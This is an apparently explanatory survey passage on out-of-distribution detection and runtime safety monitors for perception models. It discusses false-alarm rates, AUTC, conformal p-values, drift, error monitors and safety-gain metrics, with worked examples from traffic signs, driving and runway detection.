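In practice, a system would merge consecutive flagged frames into one event, so an object that looks strange for a second would raise one alarm instead of 30. If the 5,400 false alarms come in runs of 30, merging leaves 180 false events an hour, or one every 20 seconds. But the eleven OOD frames may also belong to a single object that was in view for a third of a second. In that case there is at most one true event, and at most 1 alarm in 181 is correct, or 0.55%. Merging makes the alarms easier to handle, but it reduces the true ones as well as the false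 ones.

A persistence rule, like the earlier one that required flags in three of five frames, can increase the share of alarms that are correct if false alarms are shorter than true ones. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested such rules on a monitor that checks whether a driving model's reasoning matches its planned path. The test had 92 cases, including 25 real inconsistencies. The trade-off is the same as for an OOD detector, although the monitor is not one.

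| Rule | Inconsistencies caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One flag | 22 of 25 | 16 |
| Two consecutive flags | 15 of 25 | 2 |
| Three consecutive flags | 11 of 25 | 2 |

The counts follow from the published precision and recall. Requiring a second flag removed most false alarms but lost seven detections. Requiring a third lost four more detections and removed no false alarms, presumably because the remaining errors were persistent. With two flags, the false-alarm rate was 2 in 67, or 3%. If one frame in 10,000 were OOD, a detector with this false-alarm rate and the same 60% detection rate would still be right in only 0.2% of its alarms.

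The monitor in *TRIM* can compute its score from several frames. Using eight frames instead of one reduced its false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 82.6% to 77.4%. AUROC varied by only 0.005 between windows of two and eight frames, so it would have given little reason to prefer the longer window.

Systems for continuous video often combine several of these measures. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that per-frame alarms made otherwise accurate detectors unusable. Its fire and smoke detector therefore checks a candidate's size and colour, waits for it to persist, and then temporarily pauses further alarms at that location. Longer windows can also reveal events that individual frames may not show, and *CODiT* (2022) gives the example of a car skidding on a slippery road.

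### AUTC and the scale of the scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. If ID and OOD scores are close together, a small error in the threshold can cause many wrong decisions. They propose the *area under the threshold curve* (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the false-alarm rate and the share of OOD inputs missed against the threshold λ from 0 to 1. Lower values are better.

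Both areas have a simple form. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the missed-detection curve equals one minus the average OOD score. Therefore

AUTC = ½ (1 + average ID score − average OOD score)

A perfect detector that gives every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and random scores give 0.5.

The researchers simulated scores for two imaginary detectors to illustrate the disagreement with other metrics. FPR95 here treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so it measures the share of ID inputs rejected when 95% of OOD inputs are detected.

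| Imaginary detector | AUROC | FPR95 (reversed) | AUTC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 99.0% | 4.0% | 27.1% |
| D | 98.5% | 7.2% | 20.9% |

C performs better on the standard metrics, while D performs better on AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that D may be preferable in practice because its scores are more clearly separated.

However, separation depends on the scale of the scores, which a developer can change. If two ID inputs score 0.4 and 0.5 and two OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.7, the AUTC is (1 + 0.45 − 0.65)/2 = 0.40. Replacing each score s with 1/(1 + exp(−50(s − 0.55))) changes the scores to roughly 0.001, 0.076, 0.924 and 0.999, and the AUTC falls to 0.04. The order of the scores stays the same, so the developer can still get any set of decisions that was possible before by converting the threshold to the new scale.

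The same transformation can reverse the ranking of C and D. A very steep curve centred on the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs pushes almost every score close to 0 or 1. C's AUTC then approaches the average of its two error rates at that threshold, (4.0% + 5%)/2 = 4.5%. The same treatment lowers D's AUTC only to 6.1%.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations, but this is a serious weakness in a metric for comparing detectors. Energy scores and feature distances have no natural range from 0 to 1, so someone has to choose how to convert them. The concern behind AUTC is still reasonable, because a gap between ID and OOD scores is useful if it is wide compared with how far the scores move when, for example, the camera changes. Developers can test this by keeping one threshold and measuring both error rates on data from several cameras.

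### Conformal p-values

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turn a model's scores into statements with a guaranteed error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outliers. The developer keeps n held-out ID inputs x₁ to x_n as a *calibration set* and computes, for a new input x,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with S(xᵢ) ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1)

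The system rejects x if p(x) is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. The twenty ID signs from the earlier example can serve as a calibration set. Their four highest scores were 35, 45, 55 and 80.

| Score of the foreign sign | Calibration signs scoring at least as high | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 4 | 5/21 = 0.238 |
| 50 | 2 | 3/21 = 0.143 |
| 60 | 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| 70 | 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
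| 90 | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

With α = 0.05, the system rejects only the sign that scored 90. The earlier FPR95 threshold, just above 55, also rejected the signs that scored 60 and 70. But a new ID sign has a 2 in 21 chance of scoring higher than 55, so that threshold's false-alarm rate is 9.5% on average, nearly twice the intended 5%.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new input is ID and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so the chance that it is among the top k is k/(n + 1). This holds for any scoring function and any data distribution.

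The guarantee holds exactly even for a detector that ignores the image and draws a random number as its score. That detector rejects only 5% of OOD inputs, the same fraction as for in-distribution inputs, so the p-value bounds false alarms but not missed detections.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees "not strong" for this reason. A developer has only one calibration set, whose highest scores may be unusually low. For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate with a given set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

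With 100 calibration inputs and α = 10%, there is about a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 inputs, Bates and colleagues consider it very unlikely to exceed even 12%. Lower false-alarm rates are harder to calibrate for, because the relative spread of the true rate is roughly 1/√(nα). For the camera, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% with a relative spread of 10% would take a million calibration frames, or more than nine hours of video, assuming all the frames are independent.

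Developers can allow for bad luck by making the test stricter. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a p-value cutoff that keeps the false-alarm rate below α with a stated probability, such as 90%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply a similar correction to benchmark results. To be 99% sure of not underestimating false alarms, they lowered the AUROCs in OpenOOD by roughly 1 or 2 points, which is more than many published improvements. For near-OOD images with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC of nearest neighbours fell from 0.907 to 0.897.

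Bates and colleagues also use p-values to control the share of alarms that are false, which was too high in the camera example. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at or below α, again on average over calibration sets.

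For an hour of video and α = 10%, rejecting eleven frames would require eleven p-values of at most 11 × 0.1/108,000, or about 0.00001. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set would need at least 98,000 frames. The procedure also requires the whole batch before any frame can be rejected, so it could help someone reviewing a recording but not a car that has to react while moving.

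### Video and drift

The counting argument requires the calibration inputs and the new ID inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Video frames are not exchangeable, because each one closely resembles its neighbours. If a developer records twenty drives, one of them into low sun, and calibrates on all the frames, a 5% false-alarm rate could mean that the detector flags almost every frame from the low-sun drive and almost none from the others.

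Calibrating on whole drives can limit the chance of any false alarm during a drive. If a drive's score is the highest score of any of its frames, a p-value for the drive bounds that chance. But each drive provides only one calibration example, so an α of 5% requires at least nineteen drives, and the threshold will be much higher than one calibrated on single frames. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a monitor for robots on whole successful runs, using a threshold that changes over time. Its guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is doubtful when the robot attempts a task it has never performed.

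Drift breaks the assumption even if the developer samples the data carefully. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate more. A threshold set on images from a new camera may reject far more than 5% of ordinary images once the camera has aged. An alarm therefore has several possible causes. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists an OOD input, a rare ID input, and training data that were not independent and identically distributed.

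P-values can also help detect the drift itself. A *conformal martingale*, one of the tools in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), works like a gambler who bets that the data are no longer exchangeable. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and might multiply it by 0.5/√p after each p-value p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged and 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the stake from 1 to 125.

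If the p-values are independent and uniform, as they are under exchangeability with the right construction, the bets are fair on average, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the system runs. Ordinary video would soon violate this condition, so a developer would have to use widely spaced frames or whole drives. *CODiT* instead combines several p-values for each window using Fisher's method, which also requires them to be independent. Bates and colleagues show that sharing one calibration set makes the p-values slightly dependent. The effect is negligible for short windows, but in a test on three times as many inputs as the calibration set contains, it raises a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to 20.5%.

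### Thresholds that change during operation

The threshold could change as conditions change. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights the calibration scores unequally so that the threshold can adapt to data that are not exchangeable. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) recomputes the threshold on every batch with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups to maximize the variance between them.

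Otsu's method needs no labels, but it always splits the scores into two groups. If a batch contains only ID inputs and their scores follow a bell curve, it puts the threshold in the middle and rejects half the inputs. For a camera with one OOD frame in 10,000, most batches would contain only ID frames. The method makes more sense where OOD inputs are common.

Detectors that also update their memory of what is unfamiliar can do more harm. Some store the most unusual inputs in each batch as examples of OOD data and compare later inputs with them. When a batch contains no OOD inputs, they store unusual ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then look more unfamiliar, so the detector stores more of them. Balachandran, an independent researcher, simulated streams in which at most 10% of inputs were OOD and arrived in bursts. More than 90% of the examples stored as OOD were ID, and AUROC was 0.163 lower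 on average than when the detector was not updated.

Balachandran's remedy judges each candidate against a fixed reserve of ID data. This stopped the collapse and kept false alarms at an average of 5.6%, below the 10% target, but it did not improve detection over the unchanged detector. Nobody else appears to have replicated these results yet, but they make it hard to justify updating such a memory without labels when OOD inputs are rare.

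No method can fully solve the problem without labels, because some changes look identical. If 5% more traffic signs start to look strange, the cause may be dirt on the lens or the arrival of foreign signs. When both produce the same scores, a threshold that adjusts to the dirt will also accept the foreign signs. Balachandran proves that any label-free method that keeps false alarms at or below α in one case can have a detection rate of at most

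α / (π + α(1 − π))

in the other. With α = 10% and π = 5%, the limit is 69%. With π at one in 10,000, it is almost 100% for an α of 5% but only 50% for an α of 0.01%, the level at which the camera's alarms became useful.

People can supply the missing labels. In the method of Yamada and colleagues, an expert labels every rejected input and a random sample of the accepted ones, 20% in their main experiments. Each OOD input in the sample counts five times, which gives an unbiased estimate of how many OOD inputs the system accepts. The method then chooses the threshold that accepts the most ID inputs while keeping the estimated share of OOD inputs accepted, plus a safety margin, below 5%. It also retrains the scoring function as OOD examples accumulate. In tests with a stable mix of OOD images, it kept missed detections below 5% and accepted over 40% more ID images than a method that used the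 energy score and adapted only the threshold.

This controls the error that conformal p-values do not control, but it requires many labelled OOD examples. The system rejects every input until it has collected enough of them. With a failure probability of 10% and 100 candidate thresholds, the proven bound requires about 25,500. At eleven an hour, the camera would take more than 2,000 hours to supply them, and a person would have to label every frame. The experiments used a looser margin without a proof, and 20% of their inputs were OOD. When the researchers switched to OOD images that were harder to detect, missed detections exceeded 5% until the system had adapted.

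*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits labelling to 5% of a stream of medical images. It uses Otsu's method to estimate a boundary and asks a physician about images that the detector would narrowly accept. It stores the features of the labelled images and adjusts each new image's score according to whether the image is more similar to the ID or the OOD examples. Average FPR95 on four benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and on a breast-tissue benchmark FPR95 fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%. The tests used benchmark labels instead of physicians, who might disagree or make mistakes.

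*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) finds that exchangeability fails when a model that adapts itself also supplies the scores for its own monitor, so alarms based on conformal p-values lose their guarantee. A threshold that adapts to the data can also hide gradual deterioration. For example, as a lens gets dirtier, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% while the classifier's predictions get worse. A developer who adapts the threshold should therefore also record how many inputs the original one would have rejected.

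### What the metrics leave out

The standard metrics count every missed OOD input equally. For a car, missing an unfamiliar advertisement beside the road may have no consequences, while missing an unfamiliar vehicle ahead can be fatal. A detector that misses only 5% of OOD inputs could still be unacceptable if the misses are concentrated among the dangerous inputs.

The standard metrics also ignore timing. Suppose a strange object is in view for ten seconds and two detectors each flag it in 70% of the frames. One misses it for the first three seconds and the other for the last three. Their frame-level results are identical, but a car at 90 km/h would travel 75 metres before the first detector flagged the object.

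The metrics also leave out the consequences of a rejection, which depend on how it is handled. Having a radiologist read one more scan takes a few minutes, while braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash. In the original camera example, the system raises about 714 false alarms for every OOD frame it catches. If all false alarms are equally harmful, the detector is worth using at that threshold only if a missed OOD frame is on average at least 714 times as harmful as a false alarm.

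## Detecting unfamiliar inputs versus detecting wrong predictions

A system usually rejects a prediction because it might be wrong, whereas an OOD score measures how unfamiliar the input is. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions often occur together, but a traffic-sign classifier may read a stop sign correctly in unfamiliar light fog and misread a dirty one in familiar clear weather.

### The four cases

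Suppose the sign reader processes 1,000 images: 900 ordinary signs, 80 signs in fog and 20 foreign signs. It reads 882 of the ordinary signs and 60 of the foggy ones correctly. It gets all the foreign signs wrong. A perfect OOD detector that counts fog as OOD gives this result:

| Input | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar (900) | 882, all accepted | 18, all accepted |
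| Unfamiliar (100) | 60, all rejected | 40, all rejected |

The detector has an AUROC of 1, yet it rejects 60 good predictions and accepts 18 of the 58 bad ones. If the developer counts fog as ID instead, a perfect detector rejects only the 20 foreign signs. It accepts all the good predictions but also 38 bad ones. Better OOD detection cannot help in either case, because the detector already separates ID from OOD inputs without error.

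### Judging a monitor by the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by whether it rejects the model's wrong predictions. (A runtime monitor is any component that checks a model during operation and can reject its output.) They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it predicts correctly:

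D_f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}

Any other input is *out-of-model-scope* (OMS), whether it is familiar or not. In the example, a perfect OMS monitor rejects exactly the 58 wrong predictions. Retraining the classifier changes which predictions are wrong, and so changes the ideal OMS monitor, but the ideal OOD detector depends only on the task and the training data.

They also consider OMS the clearer concept. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is a matter of opinion at which step the images become OOD, but anyone with the labels can check whether a prediction is correct. (Even this is not always clear-cut, since a badly damaged picture of a dog may no longer show a dog.)

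One study tested how much the difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions matters. It used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers as ID data and paired each with nine OOD datasets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained images altered by an attacker. Testing each pair with two networks gave 54 tests.

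A perfect OOD detector, simulated using the true ID and OOD labels, caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median test on new classes. It did worse on changes in appearance and on attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

The 93% figure would be much lower in a system that rarely receives OOD inputs. Suppose a classifier is 93.7% accurate on ID inputs and always wrong on new classes. If half of the inputs belong to new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/(1 + 0.063), or 94%, of the errors. If only one input in 100 does, the detector catches 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.063), or 14%, because the other 86% of the errors are on ID inputs.

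Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on what the monitors had to detect. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but did not stand out as much at catching OOD inputs. The other five monitors used the threshold with the best F1 score, which weakens the comparison because a developer can't find that threshold without labelled failures.

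Developers should leave misclassified training images out when they fit a monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tend to be outliers, and a single outlier can stretch a box. Without them, the box monitor caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%. About 68% of its rejections were justified in both cases.

### The softmax baseline under a common test

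*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compares methods from four research fields that all try to identify unreliable predictions but had rarely tested their methods against one another's. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, counts any wrong prediction as a failure, whatever its cause.

The metric is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the error rate among the predictions accepted at each possible confidence cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs. If four predictions, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 14.6%. Moving the wrong prediction to last place lowers the average to 6.3%.

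Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. The ConfidNet method ranked predictions better than softmax with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout version had the better AURC on both datasets.

The table gives AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better. In the second row, the network has learned broad categories, and the images show kinds of objects that belong to those categories but were absent from training.

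| Test images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object in known categories | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Results were similar on the other datasets, which include tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Maximum softmax probability, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every type of shift except new classes. No method beat it across the full range. The OOD detectors did better only on new classes, and usually by a small margin. The protocol also slightly favoured them there, because it leaves out misclassified ID images when measuring the detection of new classes.

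Earlier comparisons may have underrated the softmax baseline because of rounding error. Computers normally store probabilities with 32 bits, and when a network is very confident, many of its probabilities round to exactly 1 and tie. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the softmax score's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the problem.

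FD-Shifts also tested splitting uncertainty into a data part and a model part using dropout. The model part was no better at detecting failures under distribution shift. This is evidence against relying on that split with dropout, though the benchmark did not include ensembles of separately trained networks.

### Selective classification with OOD inputs

A *selective classifier* may decline to answer. In the traditional version of the problem, all inputs are ID and the aim is to reject the ones it would get wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, add OOD inputs from new classes and give each accepted input a loss:

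- 0 for a correctly classified ID input
- β for a misclassified ID input
- 1 − β for an OOD input

When the aim is to minimise the average loss on accepted inputs, mistaking an ID input for OOD does no harm if the classifier would have misclassified it anyway. A method can therefore get better at OOD detection but worse at reducing this loss if it accepts more misclassified ID inputs, as the newer detectors did in the tests by Krumpl and colleagues.

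Xia and Bouganis found this effect in a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROC for separating two kinds of bad input from correctly classified ID images.

| Score | Misclassified ID images | OOD images (average of nine datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |
| ViM's residual alone | 0.476 | 0.585 |
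| SIRC | about 0.90 | 0.926 |

The energy score's AUROC is 0.011 higher than softmax's for detecting OOD images but 0.083 lower for detecting misclassified ID images. Because the network misclassified 19% of ID images, the energy score would have the higher combined AUROC only if at least about 60% of inputs were OOD, which is far more than most deployed systems receive.

SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, keeps the softmax score and increases it when a second score indicates an unfamiliar input:

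S(x) = (1 − p_max) · (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

Here s is a familiarity score, such as the negated length of ViM's residual. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average of s on ID data, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with average s, the second factor is only 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on softmax confidence. When s is six standard deviations below average, the factor is 21, and a prediction with 98% confidence gets the same combined score as a prediction with about 60% confidence on an input with average s.

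Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting an ID input, c_out the cost of accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out the cost of accepting a misclassified ID input. The system should reject x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max_k p(k|x)) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

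The first term measures doubt about the label, and the second measures how much more likely x is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. If c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.4, the threshold is 0.1.

| Image | Highest class probability | p_out/p_in | Left side of the rule | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear stop sign | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.009 | Accept |
| Half-hidden sign | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.154 | Reject |
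| Slightly odd sign | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Accept |
| Foreign sign | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0.810 | Reject |

Softmax probabilities alone aren't enough to apply this rule. Suppose a network is trained on three classes. One image has a 30% chance of belonging to each class and a 10% chance of belonging to none of them. Another has a 10% chance of belonging to each class and a 70% chance of belonging to none of them. An ideal softmax classifier assigns each class a probability of one third for both images, because it divides all the probability among the three classes.

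The difficulty is that ID data do not determine the ratio p_out/p_in. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced it with existing OOD scores, and the results depended heavily on which score they used. With ViM's residual, their rule beat plain softmax on five of eight OOD datasets for ImageNet and did worse on three, including textures. With a score based on the size of the feature vector, it did worse on all eight. SIRC is a more modest method, but it stays close to softmax when the second score is useless.

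Both formulations count every accepted OOD input as a loss. This makes sense for new classes, where no answer can be right, but in the fog example it would penalise a system for accepting the 60 signs that the classifier identified correctly.

### Luck and missing labels

One objection to judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions is that a correct prediction on an unfamiliar input may be luck. In thick fog, a network might output "stop" for any red blur, which is right for a stop sign but wrong for a no-entry sign. A test would still penalize a monitor for rejecting the lucky prediction. This concern is serious for a small test. A large test also includes the unlucky predictions, which show that a red blur is weak evidence of a stop sign. Luck also can't explain 80% accuracy on brightened images from ten classes. However, a large test averages out luck only for the mix of signs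 and weather it contains.

A stronger reply is that developers can't label errors in conditions they have not foreseen. Similarly, Dario and colleagues call the model scope a purely theoretical set because knowing it would require the correct answer for every possible input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) compared datasets for choosing a monitor's threshold. Thresholds chosen without examples of the threat the monitor would face gave clearly different results from those chosen with them, and adding generic examples of threats could make a monitor worse.

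This is a good reason not to rely only on a monitor tuned to known errors. It is a weaker argument for OOD benchmarks, because researchers must also choose the OOD images in advance. Where labelled data exist, ignoring whether the predictions are right makes little sense. For conditions without labelled data, an input check at least has the advantage that developers can set its threshold using ID data alone.

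### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics for the effect of a monitor on the whole system. In their simplest form, each is a share of all inputs:

- **Safety gain:** wrong predictions that the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard:** wrong predictions that the monitor accepts.
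- **Availability cost:** correct predictions that the monitor rejects.

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. In the example with 1,000 signs, the perfect OOD detector that rejects foggy and foreign signs has a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.018 and an availability cost of 0.060. A perfect error monitor would have a safety gain of 0.058, with no residual hazard or availability cost.

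The general form replaces these counts with two estimates for each prediction, a safety value that reflects the system's future hazards and a mission value that reflects its future progress. Safety gain is the average safety value with the monitor minus the average without it. This measure can account for the fact that failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less dangerous than failing to detect one on the road.

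It also accounts for harm caused by rejections. Suppose each accepted error in the sign example reduces safety by 1 unit and each rejection reduces it by 0.5, because the car brakes suddenly. Rejecting the 40 errors gains 20 units, but rejecting the 60 correct predictions loses 30. The safety gain is −10/1,000 = −0.010, so the car would be safer without the OOD detector, even though the detector is perfect.

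The metrics need a labelled test set that represents the system's operating conditions, and the results apply only to the model and conditions tested. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three metrics to evaluate a monitor for a car's perception software.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the metrics to an object detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They sort monitors by the information each one uses. ODD monitors check the operating conditions, OOD monitors check only the input data, and OMS monitors check the model's internal features or outputs. An abnormal feature may come from an unusual input or a model error, so they do not count checks on features as OOD detection.

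Under this scheme, most of the best-known "OOD detectors" are error monitors, including maximum softmax probability, ODIN, the energy score, ReAct, nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance. Dario and colleagues conclude that researchers should always test them on how well they distinguish the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. That is sensible, but calling a method an error monitor does not mean it detects errors well. ViM's residual, which also comes from the features, did no better than chance at finding misclassified ID images.

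Their object detector was a small network, YOLOv5-n, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box or placed its box too inaccurately. Three monitors ran in sequence:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a standard approach. For example, the aircraft had to be at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and tilted sideways by no more than 10°.
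2. The input monitor checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the training images.
3. The error monitor was a box monitor on the network's logits, fitted only to correct detections.

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated safety gain from rejecting the same share of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
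| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD and error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the three monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. But they rejected about 690 correct predictions along with about 215 wrong ones. Much of the improvement came from rejecting 41% of the images. The error rate among the remaining images was 17.7%, only slightly below the original 20.2%.

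The error monitor did best for the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. The other two barely beat random rejection on these mostly normal images. The monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images independently at random would show the same pattern.

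### The same monitors on damaged images

The second experiment added noise, blur, fog or extra brightness to the test images at three levels of severity. The recorded position and angles stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect these changes. These are some of the results for the other two monitors.

| Damage | Hazard without a monitor | Input monitor: hazard / cost | Error monitor: hazard / cost |
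| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0 / 0.679 | 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0 / 0.184 | 0.769 / 0.085 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.213 / 0.090 |

With light noise, the input monitor removed all the hazard by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. This is almost the same as switching the network off, which is a good response to heavy noise, when most predictions are wrong, but discards mostly correct predictions under light noise. The monitor also missed most of the errors under medium frosted blur, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four statistics.

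The error monitor failed badly on images with heavy noise. It rejected 13% of them, and the network was wrong on only 36% of those it rejected, compared with 82% of all the noisy images. One likely reason is that noise often stops the network from finding the runway, which leaves the monitor no bounding box to check.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is rare. But they conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for a safety-critical system.

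The written ODD for this system requires clear daylight without fog, but the ODD monitor could not enforce that rule because it had no weather data. The input monitor was therefore following the specification when it rejected foggy images, even though the metric penalized it for every correct prediction it rejected.

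## Using a detector in a safety-critical system

A detector prevents harm only if its alarm reaches the machine's controller in time and the controller has a safer action available. Benchmark scores don't measure either condition.

### From the camera to the brakes

Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system into four stages: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Suppose a sofa lies in the path of a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second). The times below are invented.

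| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The camera takes its next picture | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| The network and the detector process the picture | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| The monitor waits for two more flagged frames | 0.2 s | 5 m |
| The planning software decides to brake | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² | 4.2 s | 52 m |

The detector therefore has to flag the sofa while it is still about 65 metres away. By the earlier estimate, a half-metre box returns only about four lidar points at 50 metres, so a small object may not give the detector enough data until it is too late to stop. If the detector occasionally takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the car travels another 10 metres. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report run times and even fewer consider the worst case.

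The planning software must also handle rejections safely. Suppose the network labels a sofa on the road "car" and the detector rejects that label. If the software then deletes the box, the planner will treat the road as empty, which is more dangerous than treating the sofa as a car. The software should keep the box and treat it as an obstacle of unknown type.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A blurred road sign may become readable in the next frame, but waiting will not help if the network never learned the sign. The response also depends on how quickly conditions change. Lighting can fail suddenly in a warehouse where a robot works, while crops grow slowly around an agricultural robot. An emergency stop is usually the wrong response to a slow change. The developer may instead need to retrain the model, refit the detector and revise the safety case.

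### When stopping is dangerous

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the fallback. Henriksson explains in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023) that the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the assistance function leaves its operational design domain (ODD). In a highly automated car, the system itself must provide the fallback.

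The time for a handover depends on how early the alarm comes. If braking takes 52 metres, an alarm 150 metres from the sofa leaves 3.9 seconds before braking must begin. An alarm at 65 metres leaves half a second, too little time for a driver who has looked away. An automated car can slow down or pull onto the shoulder, but if it stops in a motorway lane or just beyond a bend, another vehicle may hit it from behind.

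An aircraft cannot stop in the air while its pilots check an alarm. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested is meant to work between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. At an assumed 140 knots, the aircraft covers that distance in about 75 seconds and is then about 2 seconds from the runway. After an early alarm, the pilots can switch to another source of guidance or abandon the landing and climb away. In the last two seconds, they have almost no time to understand or check an alarm. Climbing away also uses fuel, and if fog caused the alarm, the fog may still be there on the next approach.

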